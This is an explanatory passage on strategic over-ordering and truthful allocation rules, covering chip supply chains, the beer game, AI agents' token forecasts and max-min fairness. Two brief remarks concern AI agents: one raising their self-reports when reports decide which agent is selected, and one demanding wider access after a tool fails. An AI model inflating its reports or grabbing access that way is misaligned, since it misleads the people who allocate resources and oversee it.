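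### Forecasts that buyers can cancel

Buyers also use forecasts to request goods they will need in a year or two. A supplier that believes a forecast starts building early. The buyer usually has no duty to buy, so it risks little by inflating a forecast to get the supplier to set capacity aside.

Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, studied forecast sharing between one of the world's largest chip manufacturers and the 78 firms that supplied its production machines. A machine cost $1.4 million on average and took longer to build than the manufacturer was willing to wait after a firm order, so the manufacturer placed "soft orders", sometimes two years or more ahead. It could change the delivery date or cancel at will, and usually made a firm order only three to six months before delivery. Industry observers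 put the cost of one hour's delay in adding capacity at more than $100,000.

The researchers collected 3,031 observations between September 1999 and July 2001. They measured forecast inflation by the share of soft orders that the manufacturer later cancelled. Only 53% of soft orders became firm ones.

A cancelled order is an imperfect sign of an inflated one. The manufacturer might cancel because demand for chips had fallen or because its existing machines were performing better than expected, and the supplier couldn't check the reason. The data also extend into the industry's 2001 slump, when even honest forecasts would have turned out too high. We therefore can't tell from the level of cancellations how often the manufacturer exaggerated. The way cancellations varied with each side's past conduct is more useful evidence.

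Suppliers responded to bad forecasts by delivering later. If the manufacturer had recently cancelled many of its soft orders with a supplier, its current orders with that supplier took longer to arrive. Frequent changes to delivery dates had the same effect. Cancellations led to longer delays when the industry had more orders than it could fill, with an estimated coefficient nearly six times as large as in slack periods. In a boom, a supplier can use its capacity for other customers instead of risking it on a doubtful order.

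The manufacturer in turn cancelled a larger share of its soft orders with suppliers that had recently delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues interpret the pattern as tit-for-tat, in which each side cooperates as long as the other does and retaliates when it doesn't. They state that a week's lateness raises the likelihood of cancellation by 19 percentage points, but this treats a logit coefficient of 0.19 as a change in probability. At the average cancellation rate, that coefficient corresponds to an increase of about 5 points. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A late machine can also disrupt the plan for a factory and make later machines unnecessary, which could explain the cancellations without tit-for-tat.

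*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, by the same four researchers (Cohen, Ho and colleagues), estimated how suppliers weigh risks in deciding when to start work. Suppliers behaved as if a cancellation cost them about twice as much as a delay, and holding a finished machine about three times as much as a delay. They therefore started late, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing forecasts. These late starts hurt even a truthful buyer if its supplier has learned to distrust soft orders.

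After the study, the manufacturer began to redesign its forecasts. It would give its suppliers a range, such as five to ten machines in a year, instead of a single number that kept changing. A range shows suppliers how uncertain the buyer is, so they are less likely to see an honest revision as a broken promise. However, a buyer can still inflate both ends of the range.

### A laboratory test of costless forecasts

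Researchers studying real supply chains can't know what a buyer really expected when it sent its forecast, but experimenters can, because they choose the forecast the buyer is given. Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011), in *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*, used this to test a strong prediction of game theory. The theory predicts that a receiver should ignore a message that is free to send, binds nobody and can't be checked, if the sender always gains from exaggerating. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*.

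One player is a manufacturer and the other a supplier. The manufacturer privately learns a demand forecast between 100 and 400 units and reports it to the supplier, truthfully or not. The supplier then builds capacity. Final demand differs from the forecast by a random amount, up to 75 units either way in the version described here. The manufacturer earns 25 on each unit it sells and pays nothing for unused capacity, so it always wants the supplier to build more. The supplier pays 60 for each unit of capacity and receives 75 for each unit it sells.

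With these numbers, a supplier should build another unit only if it has at least an 80% chance of selling it. If it knew the forecast was 250, it would build 205 units. If it ignored all reports, as the theory predicts, it would build about 159 every time.

In all four versions of the game, however, manufacturers with higher forecasts sent higher reports, and suppliers who received higher reports built more. Özer and colleagues attribute this to trust. Players could not build a reputation, because they had a new anonymous partner in each round.

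The version with the weakest effect had only eight participants, a small sample for such a surprising result. Leider, Keppler and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"*, repeated that version with 44 people at the University of Michigan and 46 at Cornell. When the forecast rose by 100 units, reports rose by 75 at Michigan and 72 at Cornell, compared with 64 in the first 30 rounds of the original experiment. The theory predicts no rise. At both universities, suppliers added about 60 units of capacity for every extra 100 units reported.

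People did exaggerate, though. According to the fitted averages, a manufacturer with a forecast of 250 reported about 276 at Michigan and 287 at Cornell. Suppliers who received those reports built about 212 and 222 units, slightly above the best quantity for them, 205, but much closer to it than 159. The modest exaggeration cost the suppliers something, but they were still better off using the reports than ignoring them.

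The game has only one manufacturer, so nobody inflates a report to take supply from a rival. It tests how readily people will send a false message that earns them money and costs nothing to send, and they did so less readily than a pure profit-seeker would. Terwiesch and colleagues' manufacturer was a large firm with millions of dollars at stake on each machine, and the honesty of students playing for about $40 may not carry over to it. But the experiment does show that fear of retaliation cannot be the only thing that keeps forecasts informative, since the players had no way to retaliate.

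### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

Memory chips, the subject of the phantom orders of the 1980s, are scarce again. The shortage is mainly of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* explains that AI processors need memory made of stacked DRAM chips, and that demand for it from the big data-centre companies has reduced the supply of ordinary DRAM. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the contract price of a common DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

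Suppliers are rationing as well as raising prices. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, said in November that the company could not get enough supply under its contracts. It had to buy the rest on the spot market, for immediate delivery, at 30% to 50% above the contract price. In the same month, Wang (2026) reported in *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double* that a distributor had stopped accepting new customers because it could not fully supply its existing ones.

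A buyer in this market expects suppliers to cut its orders, so it has a strong motive to inflate them. A surplus is also less of a risk if the buyer is free to resell, because the chips are worth more than the contract price it paid.

That makes double ordering a reasonable suspicion, but high prices and unfilled contracts do not establish it, because they would look the same if every order were genuine. Han (2026), in *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026*, noted in July that delivery times were lengthening even though demand for finished products was uneven. Either phantom orders or real demand for memory from data centres would produce that mismatch. IDC (2026), a market research firm, offered a third explanation in June, which was that memory makers had learned from earlier cycles and were deliberately holding back output to let prices reflect scarcity.

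Some buyers are ordering less. According to Herbst, Apple has reportedly cut its component orders for new iPhones after raising the phones' price. When the price of memory rises more than fivefold, some needs disappear, and a buyer that pays full price for everything it receives has less reason to exaggerate than one whose supplier rations at a low price. Showing double ordering would require comparing what buyers ordered from all their suppliers with what they used, which few people outside those firms can do. Requests to connect new data centres to the electricity grid are hard to check for the same reason.

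Suppliers have been moving to long-term contracts. During the DRAM shortage of 2025, an analyst in TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* would have been surprised to see such agreements return. But by July 2026, tight supply had pushed manufacturers to lock them in, according to *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* (Han, 2026). In October, SK Hynix, one of the three largest memory makers, said that long-term agreements already covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

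A contract can discourage phantom orders if the buyer has to pay for the volume it signed for, since a firm that signs with three suppliers for the same chips will owe money to all three. If the buyer can cancel without paying, the contract is closer to the soft orders that the chip manufacturer freely cancelled. A buyer worried about shortages may also sign for more than it needs. Contracts also leave less supply for everyone else. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes companies such as Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as first in line for memory, and smaller buyers without such agreements have to compete for what remains, which gives them more reason to inflate their orders.

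Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to begin large-scale production in late 2027 or 2028, and Herbst cites him as warning that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrives. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. If buyers have been ordering twice, they will probably start cancelling around the time the new supply arrives. But a fall in AI spending would also lead to cancellations, and if it came at the same time, the memory makers would find it as hard as Cisco did to work out how much of the demand had been real.

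## Telling strategic inflation from error, caution and panic

A buyer that requests more than it needs may be gaming the allocation, miscalculating, leaving itself a safety margin, or panicking. These four causes respond to different changes in the buyer's situation, so an experimenter, or an allocator willing to vary its rules for a while, can use such changes to tell them apart.

### Four causes and their tests

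*Strategic inflation* is the part of a request that an agent adds because it expects to receive more by asking for more. An agent that inflates only to offset a cut has no reason to continue if the allocator credibly promises to fill every request in full. Strategic inflation should also disappear if the request no longer affects the allocation.

*Error* is the difference between what an agent believes it needs and what it needs. The agent's estimate can be too high or too low. An agent that is simply wrong will give the same wrong number even when nothing depends on it, and will improve only with better information or more practice.

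A *safety margin* is an amount an agent adds to its estimate because it is unsure of its need and would lose more by running out than by having some left over. The agent still has this reason to add a margin even if every request is guaranteed to be filled. The margin should shrink as the agent becomes surer of its need, or if it can easily ask for more later.

*Panic* is an increase in requests after signs of scarcity that change neither the agent's need nor what it can expect to receive. Showing the agent a shortage that can't affect it tests for panic, because a calculating agent will ignore the shortage and a panicking one will ask for more. An AI agent that keeps demanding wider access after a tool fails might fit this pattern.

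The table sets out what should happen to the excess in a request under each change.

| Cause | Every request is sure to be filled | The request has no effect on the allocation | The agent learns its exact need | The agent sees a shortage that can't affect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic inflation | Disappears | Disappears | Stays | No change |
| Error | Stays | Stays | Disappears | No change |
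| Safety margin | Stays | Disappears | Disappears | No change |
| Panic | May stay | May stay | May stay | Grows |

A test that cuts the link between request and allocation removes safety margins as well as strategic inflation, so an allocator that ran no other test would mistake cautious agents for dishonest ones. Agents may also stop trying to estimate well once nothing depends on their answer, which an experimenter can address by rewarding accuracy.

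Asking people about their motives is easier than running such tests but much less informative. In research on pandemic shopping described in The Psychologist, people who had bought extra supplies presented this as sensible planning, and some of them may have been right. Monash Lens' *Empty shelves* reports that the great majority of shoppers don't panic or hoard, and just buy a little extra in case they need it.

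### A game in which over-ordering does not pay

The beer distribution game is a role-playing exercise with four players: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills the orders from the player below and places an order with the player above. Goods normally take four weeks to arrive, or three for the factory. In the usual version, a player pays $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1.00 for each case it owes a customer.

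Sterman and Dogan studied a version that removes every strategic reason to order too much. Customers buy exactly four cases a week, and all the players know this and know that the others know it. Each supplier has one customer, so nobody competes for stock. There are no capacity limits or random events. Costs are lowest if everyone orders four cases every week.

Even so, 22% of participants placed orders of more than 100 cases, over 25 times customer demand. *When Less Leads to More*, an earlier conference paper by the same two researchers, Dogan and Sterman, describes a game with the same constant demand. Only nine of its 240 players ordered the four cases that customers demanded in each of the 48 weeks, and the largest order for a single week was 40,000 cases.

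The size of an order does not show why a player placed it. If a retailer orders 200 cases, the wholesaler has to find 200 cases or pay for the backlog, so it may place a huge order without having lost its head. The researchers therefore had to separate what a player passed on from what the player added. They did this by estimating a decision rule. In the 2005 paper, the basic rule is

order = D + a × (T − stock − b × goods on order),

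with a minimum of zero. D is the demand the player expects next, based on the orders received so far. T is the player's target for stock and goods on order. The number a is the fraction of any gap that the player tries to close each week, and b is the fraction of the goods on order that the player takes into account. For each player, the researchers looked for the values that brought the rule's orders as close as possible to the real ones.

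The value of b measures how fully a player accounts for cases that have been ordered but not yet delivered. Suppose a player is ten cases short, delivery takes four weeks, and the player tries to close the whole gap at once. If b is 1, the player orders ten extra cases and waits. If b is 0, the player forgets about those ten cases, orders ten more each week, and has ordered 40 by the time the first ten arrive. The median b in the 2005 paper was 0.16, and for 45% of players it was not significantly above zero. These players were asking for what they thought they needed, but they had undercounted the cases already on the way.

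In the basic rule, T is fixed. To look for hoarding and phantom ordering, the researchers let the targets rise when deliveries slow. A player who wants four cases a week and expects to wait four weeks needs 16 cases on order. If only half of an expected shipment arrives, the player may conclude that the wait has doubled and want 32 cases on order. The extra 16 cases strain the supplier further, deliveries fall further behind, and the target rises again. In hoarding, the player's target for stock on hand rises in the same way.

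Sterman and Dogan use "phantom ordering" for any order above what is needed to meet demand, whether or not the buyer hopes to cancel it.

In the 2005 paper, the richer rule did no better overall, but it greatly improved the fit for 16 players whose orders the basic rule had explained badly. Eleven of these were not factories, so their delivery times could vary. For these eleven, the average share of variation explained rose from 24% to 56%. Holding the expected wait at four weeks made the fit significantly worse, which suggests that these players were reacting to late deliveries. However, the researchers picked out these players after seeing the results and reported the best of several versions of the rule for each, so some improvement was likely anyway.

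Sterman and Dogan reach a firmer conclusion in the 2015 article. They found that 20% of participants showed significant hoarding and phantom ordering, raising their target stocks and their orders when deliveries faltered. This figure is based on how players reacted, while the 22% is based on the size of their orders. The pattern was especially strong among those who placed the largest orders. It also cost the players money, since their pay depended on keeping costs down.

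### Caution, error and panic in the beer game

The players had no rivals, so strategic inflation can't explain these orders, but caution could explain some of them. A player who knows that customers want four cases may still doubt that the other players will behave sensibly. Croson, Donohue and colleagues tested this in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, the experiment that Sterman and Dogan extended. They replaced a player's three partners with programs that ordered perfectly. The players' orders then swung significantly less, so distrust of partners had probably caused some of the swings. But most players still gave too little weight to goods on order, so removing the reason for caution left this error largely in place.

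Croson and colleagues also found that giving players some stock at the start made orders steadier and reduced costs. They call this "coordination stock", a buffer against what one's partners might do. Real partners do make mistakes, so a small buffer can be rational, and Sterman and Dogan's statement that hoarding is never rational in this game is a little too strong. Their statement still holds for an order of 100 cases when customers want four.

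The remaining explanation is panic. Sterman and Dogan suggest that large incoming orders and late deliveries put players under stress, which triggers an old impulse to hoard. They cite psychiatric and brain research in support, but present the link to their players as speculation. Another possibility, raised in the 2005 paper, is that people bring a habit from real markets, where ordering extra during a shortage often works. Both explanations predict the same orders. The second could also apply to a language model, whether or not it feels stress, because it has learned from what people have written about shortages.

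### What AI agents know about their own token use

An AI agent can also make an honest mistake about its needs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on eight models to predict how many tokens they would use to fix each of 500 bugs from real software projects. Before giving an estimate, an agent could read the code and run the existing tests, but it could not start on a fix. In separate runs, the researchers had agents attempt each bug four times and recorded how many tokens they used.

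The predictions were poor. The best correlation between predicted and actual token use was 0.39, for the text that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated. That accounts for about 15% of the variation between tasks. All eight models also underestimated their token use, especially of input tokens, the text a model reads.

The prompt included one worked example of an estimate, and the agents might have stuck too closely to its numbers. Bai and colleagues therefore removed the example for the two models that could follow the instructions without it. Both then underestimated even more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

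No budget depended on these predictions, so the experiment comes close to the test in which requests have no effect on allocations. It measured error, which ran in the opposite direction to shortage gaming. The same agents might answer differently if their answers set their budgets, since there is evidence that some agents raise their reports when those reports decide which agent is selected.

Forecasting token use is difficult partly because the same agent can take very different routes through the same task, so even a perfect forecaster could give only a range. Bai and colleagues found runs on one task that differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, although the run that used the most tokens out of four typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest.

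The number of tokens an agent uses is also a doubtful measure of how many it needs. The runs that used the most tokens were no more successful than those that used a moderate number, and the agents in them kept reopening and re-editing the same files. If an agent can't fix a bug, it arguably needs no tokens, since no number of them would help. Yet the agents generally used more tokens on the 100 bugs that every model failed to fix than on the 230 that every model fixed. An estimate below actual use may therefore be closer to the agent's need than it looks.

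A human supervisor could not easily correct the estimates by judging how hard each task was, because professional developers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to token use. About 11% of the bugs rated at more than an hour's work took fewer tokens than the average bug rated at under 15 minutes. Asking an agent for a more careful estimate can also be expensive. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, but those of two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task.

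### Forecasts during a run

Forecasts improve once work has begun. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a small forecasting program that learns from records of past runs and revises its estimate after each call to the model. They tested it on 240 tasks with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The program accounts for repeated text, which is easy to overlook. The model processes the whole conversation so far at each call, so anything an agent adds is processed again at every later call. If an agent opens a 10,000-token file and then makes 20 more calls, the file adds 200,000 tokens to the total. An estimate that counts the file once will be far too low. Providers charge less for repeated text, but it still uses up an allowance that counts every token.

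TokenCast's average error was 2.2% larger than the best competing method's when it forecast before a run started, but 27.8% smaller when it updated its forecast during the run. For GPT-5.4 on software bugs, the average error in the forecast total fell from 144,000 tokens at the start to 80,000 during the run. Some of that fall is automatic, because less of the run remains to be forecast, but an allocator that can wait for the first few steps will still have a much more accurate forecast.

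Agents were also too sure of their forecasts. When Ouyang and colleagues asked them for a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time, the agents' initial ranges contained it only 52.7% of the time. Updating during the run raised this to 77%. An agent that bases its safety margin on such a range will make it too small.

### Why an accurate request can still be inflated

Suppose a task takes 1 million tokens in half of all runs and 2 million in the other half. Each million tokens that an agent reserves but doesn't use costs $1, because other agents could have used them. If the agent runs out, it loses the work, which costs $5.

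| Request | Average cost of running out | Average cost of leftovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $2.50 | $0 | $2.50 |
| 1.5 million | $2.50 | $0.25 | $2.75 |
| 2 million | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The average need is 1.5 million tokens, but requesting exactly that is the worst of the three choices. An honest agent that understands the task should request 2 million. In half of its runs it will then have requested twice what it used, so an allocator that looked at only one of those runs might wrongly accuse it of gaming.

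A second agent underestimates by half. It believes the task will take either 500,000 or 1 million tokens, so its cautious request would be 1 million. But it expects the allocator to fill only half of any request, so it doubles the figure and also asks for 2 million. Comparing requests with use cannot distinguish it from the first agent, because its error and its strategic inflation cancel out.

Changing the allocation rule reveals the difference between the two agents. If the allocator guarantees to fill every request, the first agent still asks for 2 million, while the second asks for only 1 million and runs out half the time. If a developer instead corrects the second agent's forecasts without changing the allocation rule, its request rises to 4 million. Either reform would look like a failure because it exposes one of the second agent's faults, even though it fixes the other.

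A sensible margin also depends on what happens when the tokens run out. If the agent can pause with its work intact and ask for more, running out might cost only 50 cents in delay. Requesting 1 million tokens then costs 25 cents on average, while requesting 2 million costs 50 cents. An allocator that offers cheap top-ups removes the honest reason for the larger request, and can look more closely at agents that still make it.

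## Allocation rules that make the truth the best report without payments

An allocator can remove the reason for strategic inflation by choosing a rule under which an agent gains nothing by requesting more than it needs. The *uniform rule* does this for a single resource. It gives each agent the lower of its request and a common ceiling, which the allocator sets so that the allocations add up to capacity.

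To find the ceiling for the three buyers who need 20, 60 and 60 units, the supplier first divides its 100 units equally, or about 33 each. The small buyer asked for less than that, so it gets its 20, and the other two split the remaining 80 equally. Each of them asked for more than 40, so the ceiling is 40 and the buyers get 20, 40 and 40. With more agents, the allocator keeps filling requests below an equal share and dividing what remains among the others, until every remaining agent wants at least an equal share.

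Computer scientists call this rule max-min fairness. It makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, without giving any agent more than it asked for. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021) reports that it is the default in most operating systems and that many data-centre schedulers use it too.

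### Why a false request does not pay

If one of the large buyers asks for 120 instead of 60, or for any other amount above 40, the ceiling stays at 40 and so does its allocation. If it asks for 30, it gets 30 and the other large buyer gets 50. If it asks for 10, the shortage disappears and it gets 10. A buyer that can use 60 units prefers 40 to 30 or 10. The small buyer already gets exactly what it needs. If it asked for 15, it would get 15, and if it asked for 30, it would get 30, ten of which it can't use.

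The general proof follows the same pattern. Hold the other agents' requests fixed, and let M be the amount an agent would get if it asked for an unlimited quantity. M is the solution of

M + (for each other agent, its request or M, whichever is lower) = K.

For a large buyer in the example, this is M + 20 + M = 100, so M is 40. For the small buyer it is M + M + M = 100, so M is about 33.

An agent that requests r gets r or the ceiling M, whichever is lower. Raising a request that is already above M changes nobody's allocation. The agent is therefore choosing an amount between zero and M, and its own request doesn't affect M. If it needs no more than M, an honest request gets it exactly what it needs. If it needs more, an honest request gets it M, which is as close as it can get. This holds whatever the other agents request, so the uniform rule is truthful.

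The proof assumes *single-peaked preferences*, meaning that an agent is best off when its allocation equals its need and worse off the further the allocation is above or below that amount. A retailer that loses money on both missed sales and unsold stock has such preferences.

Under the uniform rule, a buyer can never do better than by asking for what it needs, but an inflated order sometimes does just as well. A large buyer that needs 60 units gets 40 whether it asks for 60 or 120. If it is unsure what the other buyers want, though, asking for 120 is risky. Should the other large buyer want only 10 units, the ceiling rises to 70, and the buyer that asked for 120 has to take ten units too many. Cachon and Lariviere's *An equilibrium analysis of linear, proportional and uniform allocation of scarce capacity* (1999) shows that when retailers face this kind of uncertainty, the uniform rule always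 has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which every retailer orders what it needs.

### Sprumont's theorem

Other rules are truthful too, but Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that only the uniform rule is also efficient and anonymous. *Efficient* here means that in a shortage the allocator hands out everything and no agent gets more than it needs. *Anonymous* means that allocations depend on the requests and not on who makes them.

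The three buyers show why only one rule meets these conditions. Suppose all three need 60 units. Anonymity and efficiency then require that each get a third of the capacity, or about 33 units. If the first buyer's need falls to 20, it could still get 33 by claiming to need 60. If the rule gave it only 15 for an honest request, a buyer that cared more about running short than about leftovers would claim 60. A truthful rule must therefore give it at least 20, and an efficient one can't give it more. That leaves 80 units for two buyers with identical requests, so each gets 40. Sprumont's general proof similarly starts with agents who all want everything and extends the result to other cases.

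Dropping any one of the conditions allows other rules. An equal split is truthful and anonymous but wasteful. The proportional rule is efficient and anonymous but rewards inflated requests. A fixed queue, in which the allocator fills each request in turn until the stock runs out, is truthful and efficient but not anonymous, because what each buyer gets depends on its place in the queue. If the small buyer is first, the buyers get 20, 60 and 20, although the last two need the same amount.

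Sprumont also proved a version of the theorem that replaces anonymity with *envy-freeness*, meaning that no agent would rather have another's allocation. The small buyer got 20 units and has no use for 40, while the large buyers got 40 each and would not prefer 20.

The theorem also covers surpluses that the allocator has to hand out in full. In Sprumont's example, a group must divide a fixed amount of work, and each member has a preferred number of hours. If the preferred hours add up to less than the work requires, the uniform rule applies a common floor instead of a ceiling, and members who wanted fewer hours than the floor work exactly that many.

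### What honesty costs

An efficient allocation in Sprumont's sense wastes nothing, but it may not put each unit where it earns the most. The uniform rule gives the small buyer everything it needs and leaves each large buyer 20 units short. Suppose each buyer is a retailer that turns away its least profitable customers first, so its first missing unit costs it $1, the second $2, and so on. A shortfall of 20 units then costs $210, and the two large buyers lose $420 between them. If the buyers got 7, 47 and 46 units instead, their shortfalls would be 13, 13 and 14, and the total loss would be $287.

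The linear rule gives roughly that division when requests are honest, but the small buyer would not be honest. If it claimed to need 40, the linear rule would take 20 units from each request and give the small buyer the 20 it wanted.

The example also explains the result in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* that no truthful rule maximises the retailers' total profits. Maximising profit means sending more units to retailers with greater need, even when every retailer is short. But if claiming a greater need brings more units, a retailer that is short will overstate its need. A truthful rule can't let a retailer that is short gain by raising its request, so it can't use the information about need that the most profitable division requires.

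The supplier may lose for a different reason. When supply turns out to be ample, retailers who inflated their orders have to buy more than they wanted, and a rule that removes the reason to inflate ends those extra sales. Losing them may also hurt the supply chain as a whole. Suppose a product costs $2 to make, the supplier charges $8, the retailer charges $10 and leftovers are worthless. The retailer will add a unit only if it has at least an 80% chance of selling it, but the unit adds to the combined profit of supplier and retailer if that chance is above 20%. The retailer therefore stocks less than would maximize their combined profit, and some inflation would raise it.

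A lower wholesale price narrows this gap. That fits Cachon and Lariviere's finding, as reported by Liu, that the uniform rule often brings the supply chain higher profits than individually responsive rules when the wholesale price is low. Liu also reports that the uniform rule often benefits both the retailers and the chain when orders under the responsive rule have no equilibrium.

Even the retailers can lose from switching to a rule that induces truthful orders, because a supplier that expects inflated orders may build more capacity. Retailers might prefer that larger supply even if it is divided less well.

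### A laboratory test of three rules

Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz (2022), in *Ordering behavior and the impact of allocation mechanisms*, tested whether people order honestly when doing so is their best strategy. A large dairy company in Western Europe that uses the proportional rule prompted the research. In laboratories in Amsterdam and Tilburg, participants played retailers supplied by one distribution centre. Each retailer knew its own demand and placed an order, and the centre divided its stock by the proportional, linear or uniform rule.

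The experiment also included surpluses, in which the centre sent out all its stock, so retailers had a reason to order too little. Suppose the centre has 100 units and two retailers can sell 40 and 30. Under the proportional rule, honest orders bring them 57 and 43. The retailer that can sell 40 would get 40 by ordering 20. Under the uniform rule, each gets 50, and neither can reduce this by ordering less.

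Gürbüz reports that 45% of orders matched true demand under the uniform rule, compared with fewer than 10% under the other two rules. The orders that didn't match were also closer to true demand under the uniform rule, and the stock went to better use. Participants exaggerated most under the linear rule, as theory predicts.

The choice of rule mattered, but more than half of orders were still untruthful under the uniform rule. Some of these may have been harmless. If two retailers can sell 80 and 60 units and the centre has 100, each gets 50 as long as both order at least 50. A participant who ordered 90 instead of 80 would count as untruthful but receive the same allocation, and so would see no bad result to learn from. Harmless misreports can't be the whole explanation, because Spiliotopoulou and colleagues found that misreporting reduced the retailers' own profits under all three rules.

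Gürbüz also found that participants paid more attention to the gap between what they had just ordered and what they received than to the gap between what they received and what they could sell. Someone who orders 60 and gets 40 sees a cut of a third, and may raise the next order even though the ceiling makes this pointless. Misreporting grew during the experiment as participants learned that others were doing it. But few consistently inflated or consistently deflated their orders. Most either told the truth or adjusted their orders up and down by similar amounts, which looks more like an attempt to correct for expected shortages and surpluses than a general desire for more.

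Ideas of fairness might also have played a part. In separate research, Spiliotopoulou (2022) asked what retailers consider a fair allocation, such as equal profits or the same fill rate for everyone. The uniform rule fills the small buyer's whole order but only two thirds of each large buyer's order. A participant who thinks fill rates should be equal could regard this as unfair and try to correct it.

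A rule that treats a village shop and a large supermarket alike is also hard to use. Spiliotopoulou and colleagues therefore designed a "tailored uniform" rule, which allows larger differences between allocations but still gives retailers no reason to misreport. Participants were about as honest under it as under the ordinary uniform rule, and it made better use of the stock when the retailers' demands differed.

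Weights are a simple way to allow for such differences. If one of the large buyers has twice the weight of the others, its ceiling is twice as high, and the buyers get 20, 27 and 53. The truth remains the best report as long as the weights don't depend on the requests. If the supplier based the weights on past orders, buyers could inflate today's order to raise tomorrow's ceiling.

### Several resources at once

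A computing job usually needs processors and memory together, so a single ceiling isn't enough. Users of shared clusters do exploit poorly designed rules. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes a cloud provider that had separate quotas for map and reduce jobs. Some users discovered that the map quota was low and ran their map jobs in the slots meant for reduce jobs.

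Ghodsi and colleagues extend max-min fairness to several resources with a rule they call *dominant resource fairness*. A user's task takes some fraction of the total supply of each resource, and the resource with the largest fraction is that user's dominant resource. The rule raises every user's share of their dominant resource at the same rate until some resource runs out.

In their example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. One user is memory-heavy, and each of its tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes. That is a ninth of the processors and two ninths of the memory, so memory is its dominant resource. The other user is processor-heavy, and each of its tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, which is a third of the processors and an eighteenth of the memory.

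If the memory-heavy user runs y tasks and the processor-heavy user runs z, equal dominant shares require 2y/9 = z/3. The processors run out when y + 3z = 9. Solving the two equations gives y = 3 and z = 2, so the memory-heavy user gets 3 processors and 12 gigabytes, and the processor-heavy user gets 6 processors and 2 gigabytes. Each has two thirds of its dominant resource. Four gigabytes are left over, but neither user can use them without more processors.

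Users could lie about how much of each resource a task needs. The table shows the results of four such lies, assuming a user gets some value from part of a task.

| User who lies | Claimed need per task | What the user gets | Tasks it can run | Tasks if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-heavy | 2 processors, 4 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 | 3 |
| Memory-heavy | 0.5 processors, 4 GB | 1.8 processors, 14.4 GB | 1.8 | 3 |
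| Processor-heavy | 3 processors, 2 GB | 6 processors, 4 GB | 2 | 2 |
| Processor-heavy | 3 processors, 4 GB | 5.4 processors, 7.2 GB | 1.8 | 2 |

A user can't gain by lying when every user needs some of every resource. If the lie leaves the common dominant share the same or lower, the liar gets no more of its own dominant resource than it would by being honest. If the lie raises the common share, the other users get more of every resource, including the one that runs out under honest reports. That leaves less of it for the liar, who can then run fewer tasks. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) extends the result to users who don't need every resource, and proves that even a group of users can't gain by coordinating their lies.

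Trading can be easier to manipulate. Ghodsi and colleagues give an example in which each user starts with half of every resource and they trade at competitive prices. The processor-heavy user can raise its share of the processors from 55% to 60% by claiming to need 2 gigabytes of memory per task instead of 1. But if both users reported honestly, trading would leave less of the cluster idle.

The conflict between honesty and total value is also sharper with several resources. If one user needs only processors, one needs only memory and 98 need both in equal proportions, dominant resource fairness gives each user 1/99 of its dominant resource, so the shares add up to about 1. Giving all the processors to the first user and all the memory to the second would raise the total to 2, but the other 98 would get nothing. Parkes and colleagues prove that with m resources, every truthful rule falls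 to roughly 1/m of the best possible total in the worst case.

### Tasks that are worthless unless finished

A retailer with 40 units can serve 40 customers, but a program with two thirds of the memory it needs may not run at all. If the two large buyers in the opening example each had a job that needed at least 60 units, the uniform rule would leave both jobs unfinished and waste 80 units. Giving one buyer 60 units would complete its job. Parkes and colleagues prove that when tasks are indivisible, no truthful rule can both avoid every such waste and guarantee each agent at least as much value as an equal split.

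An agent may also gain by asking for too little. The agent from earlier, whose task is equally likely to use 1 million or 2 million tokens, does best to ask for 2 million if the allocator can fill any request. But if the uniform rule sets a ceiling of 1.5 million, asking for 2 million costs the agent $2.75 on average, while asking for 1 million costs $2.50. The extra half million tokens are too few if the task needs 2 million and go unused if it needs 1 million. The agent's preferences have two peaks, so the proof of truthfulness no longer applies. This understatement does no harm, since it frees tokens for other agents.

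### When a surplus is worth something

The small buyer reports its need of 20 honestly because it doesn't want a 21st unit. Suppose instead that it had some minor use for surplus units, making each worth a tenth as much as a unit it needs.

| Small buyer's request | Allocations | Value to the small buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20, 40, 40 | 20 |
| 30 | 30, 35, 35 | 21 |
| 40 or more | 33, 33, 33 | 21.3 |

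The small buyer gains the equivalent of one useful unit by asking for 30, while the large buyers lose ten. The lie is worthwhile if the small buyer places any positive value on surplus units. If all the buyers think this way, everyone asks for as much as possible and the uniform rule becomes an equal split.

The rule is still formally truthful, because a buyer that always prefers more has its peak at the whole capacity and reports that peak correctly by requesting everything. But the supplier wanted to know how much the buyer's task required, and the request no longer contains that information. An agent that is indifferent to surplus has no reason either to inflate its request or to avoid inflating it.

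Fikioris and colleagues describe two truthful rules for repeated allocation from earlier research on users who value units beyond their demand at a lower rate. One guarantees each user at least the value of an equal share but may waste units. The other comes close to both guaranteeing that value and avoiding waste, but only under strong assumptions, such as demands drawn independently each round from the same distribution.

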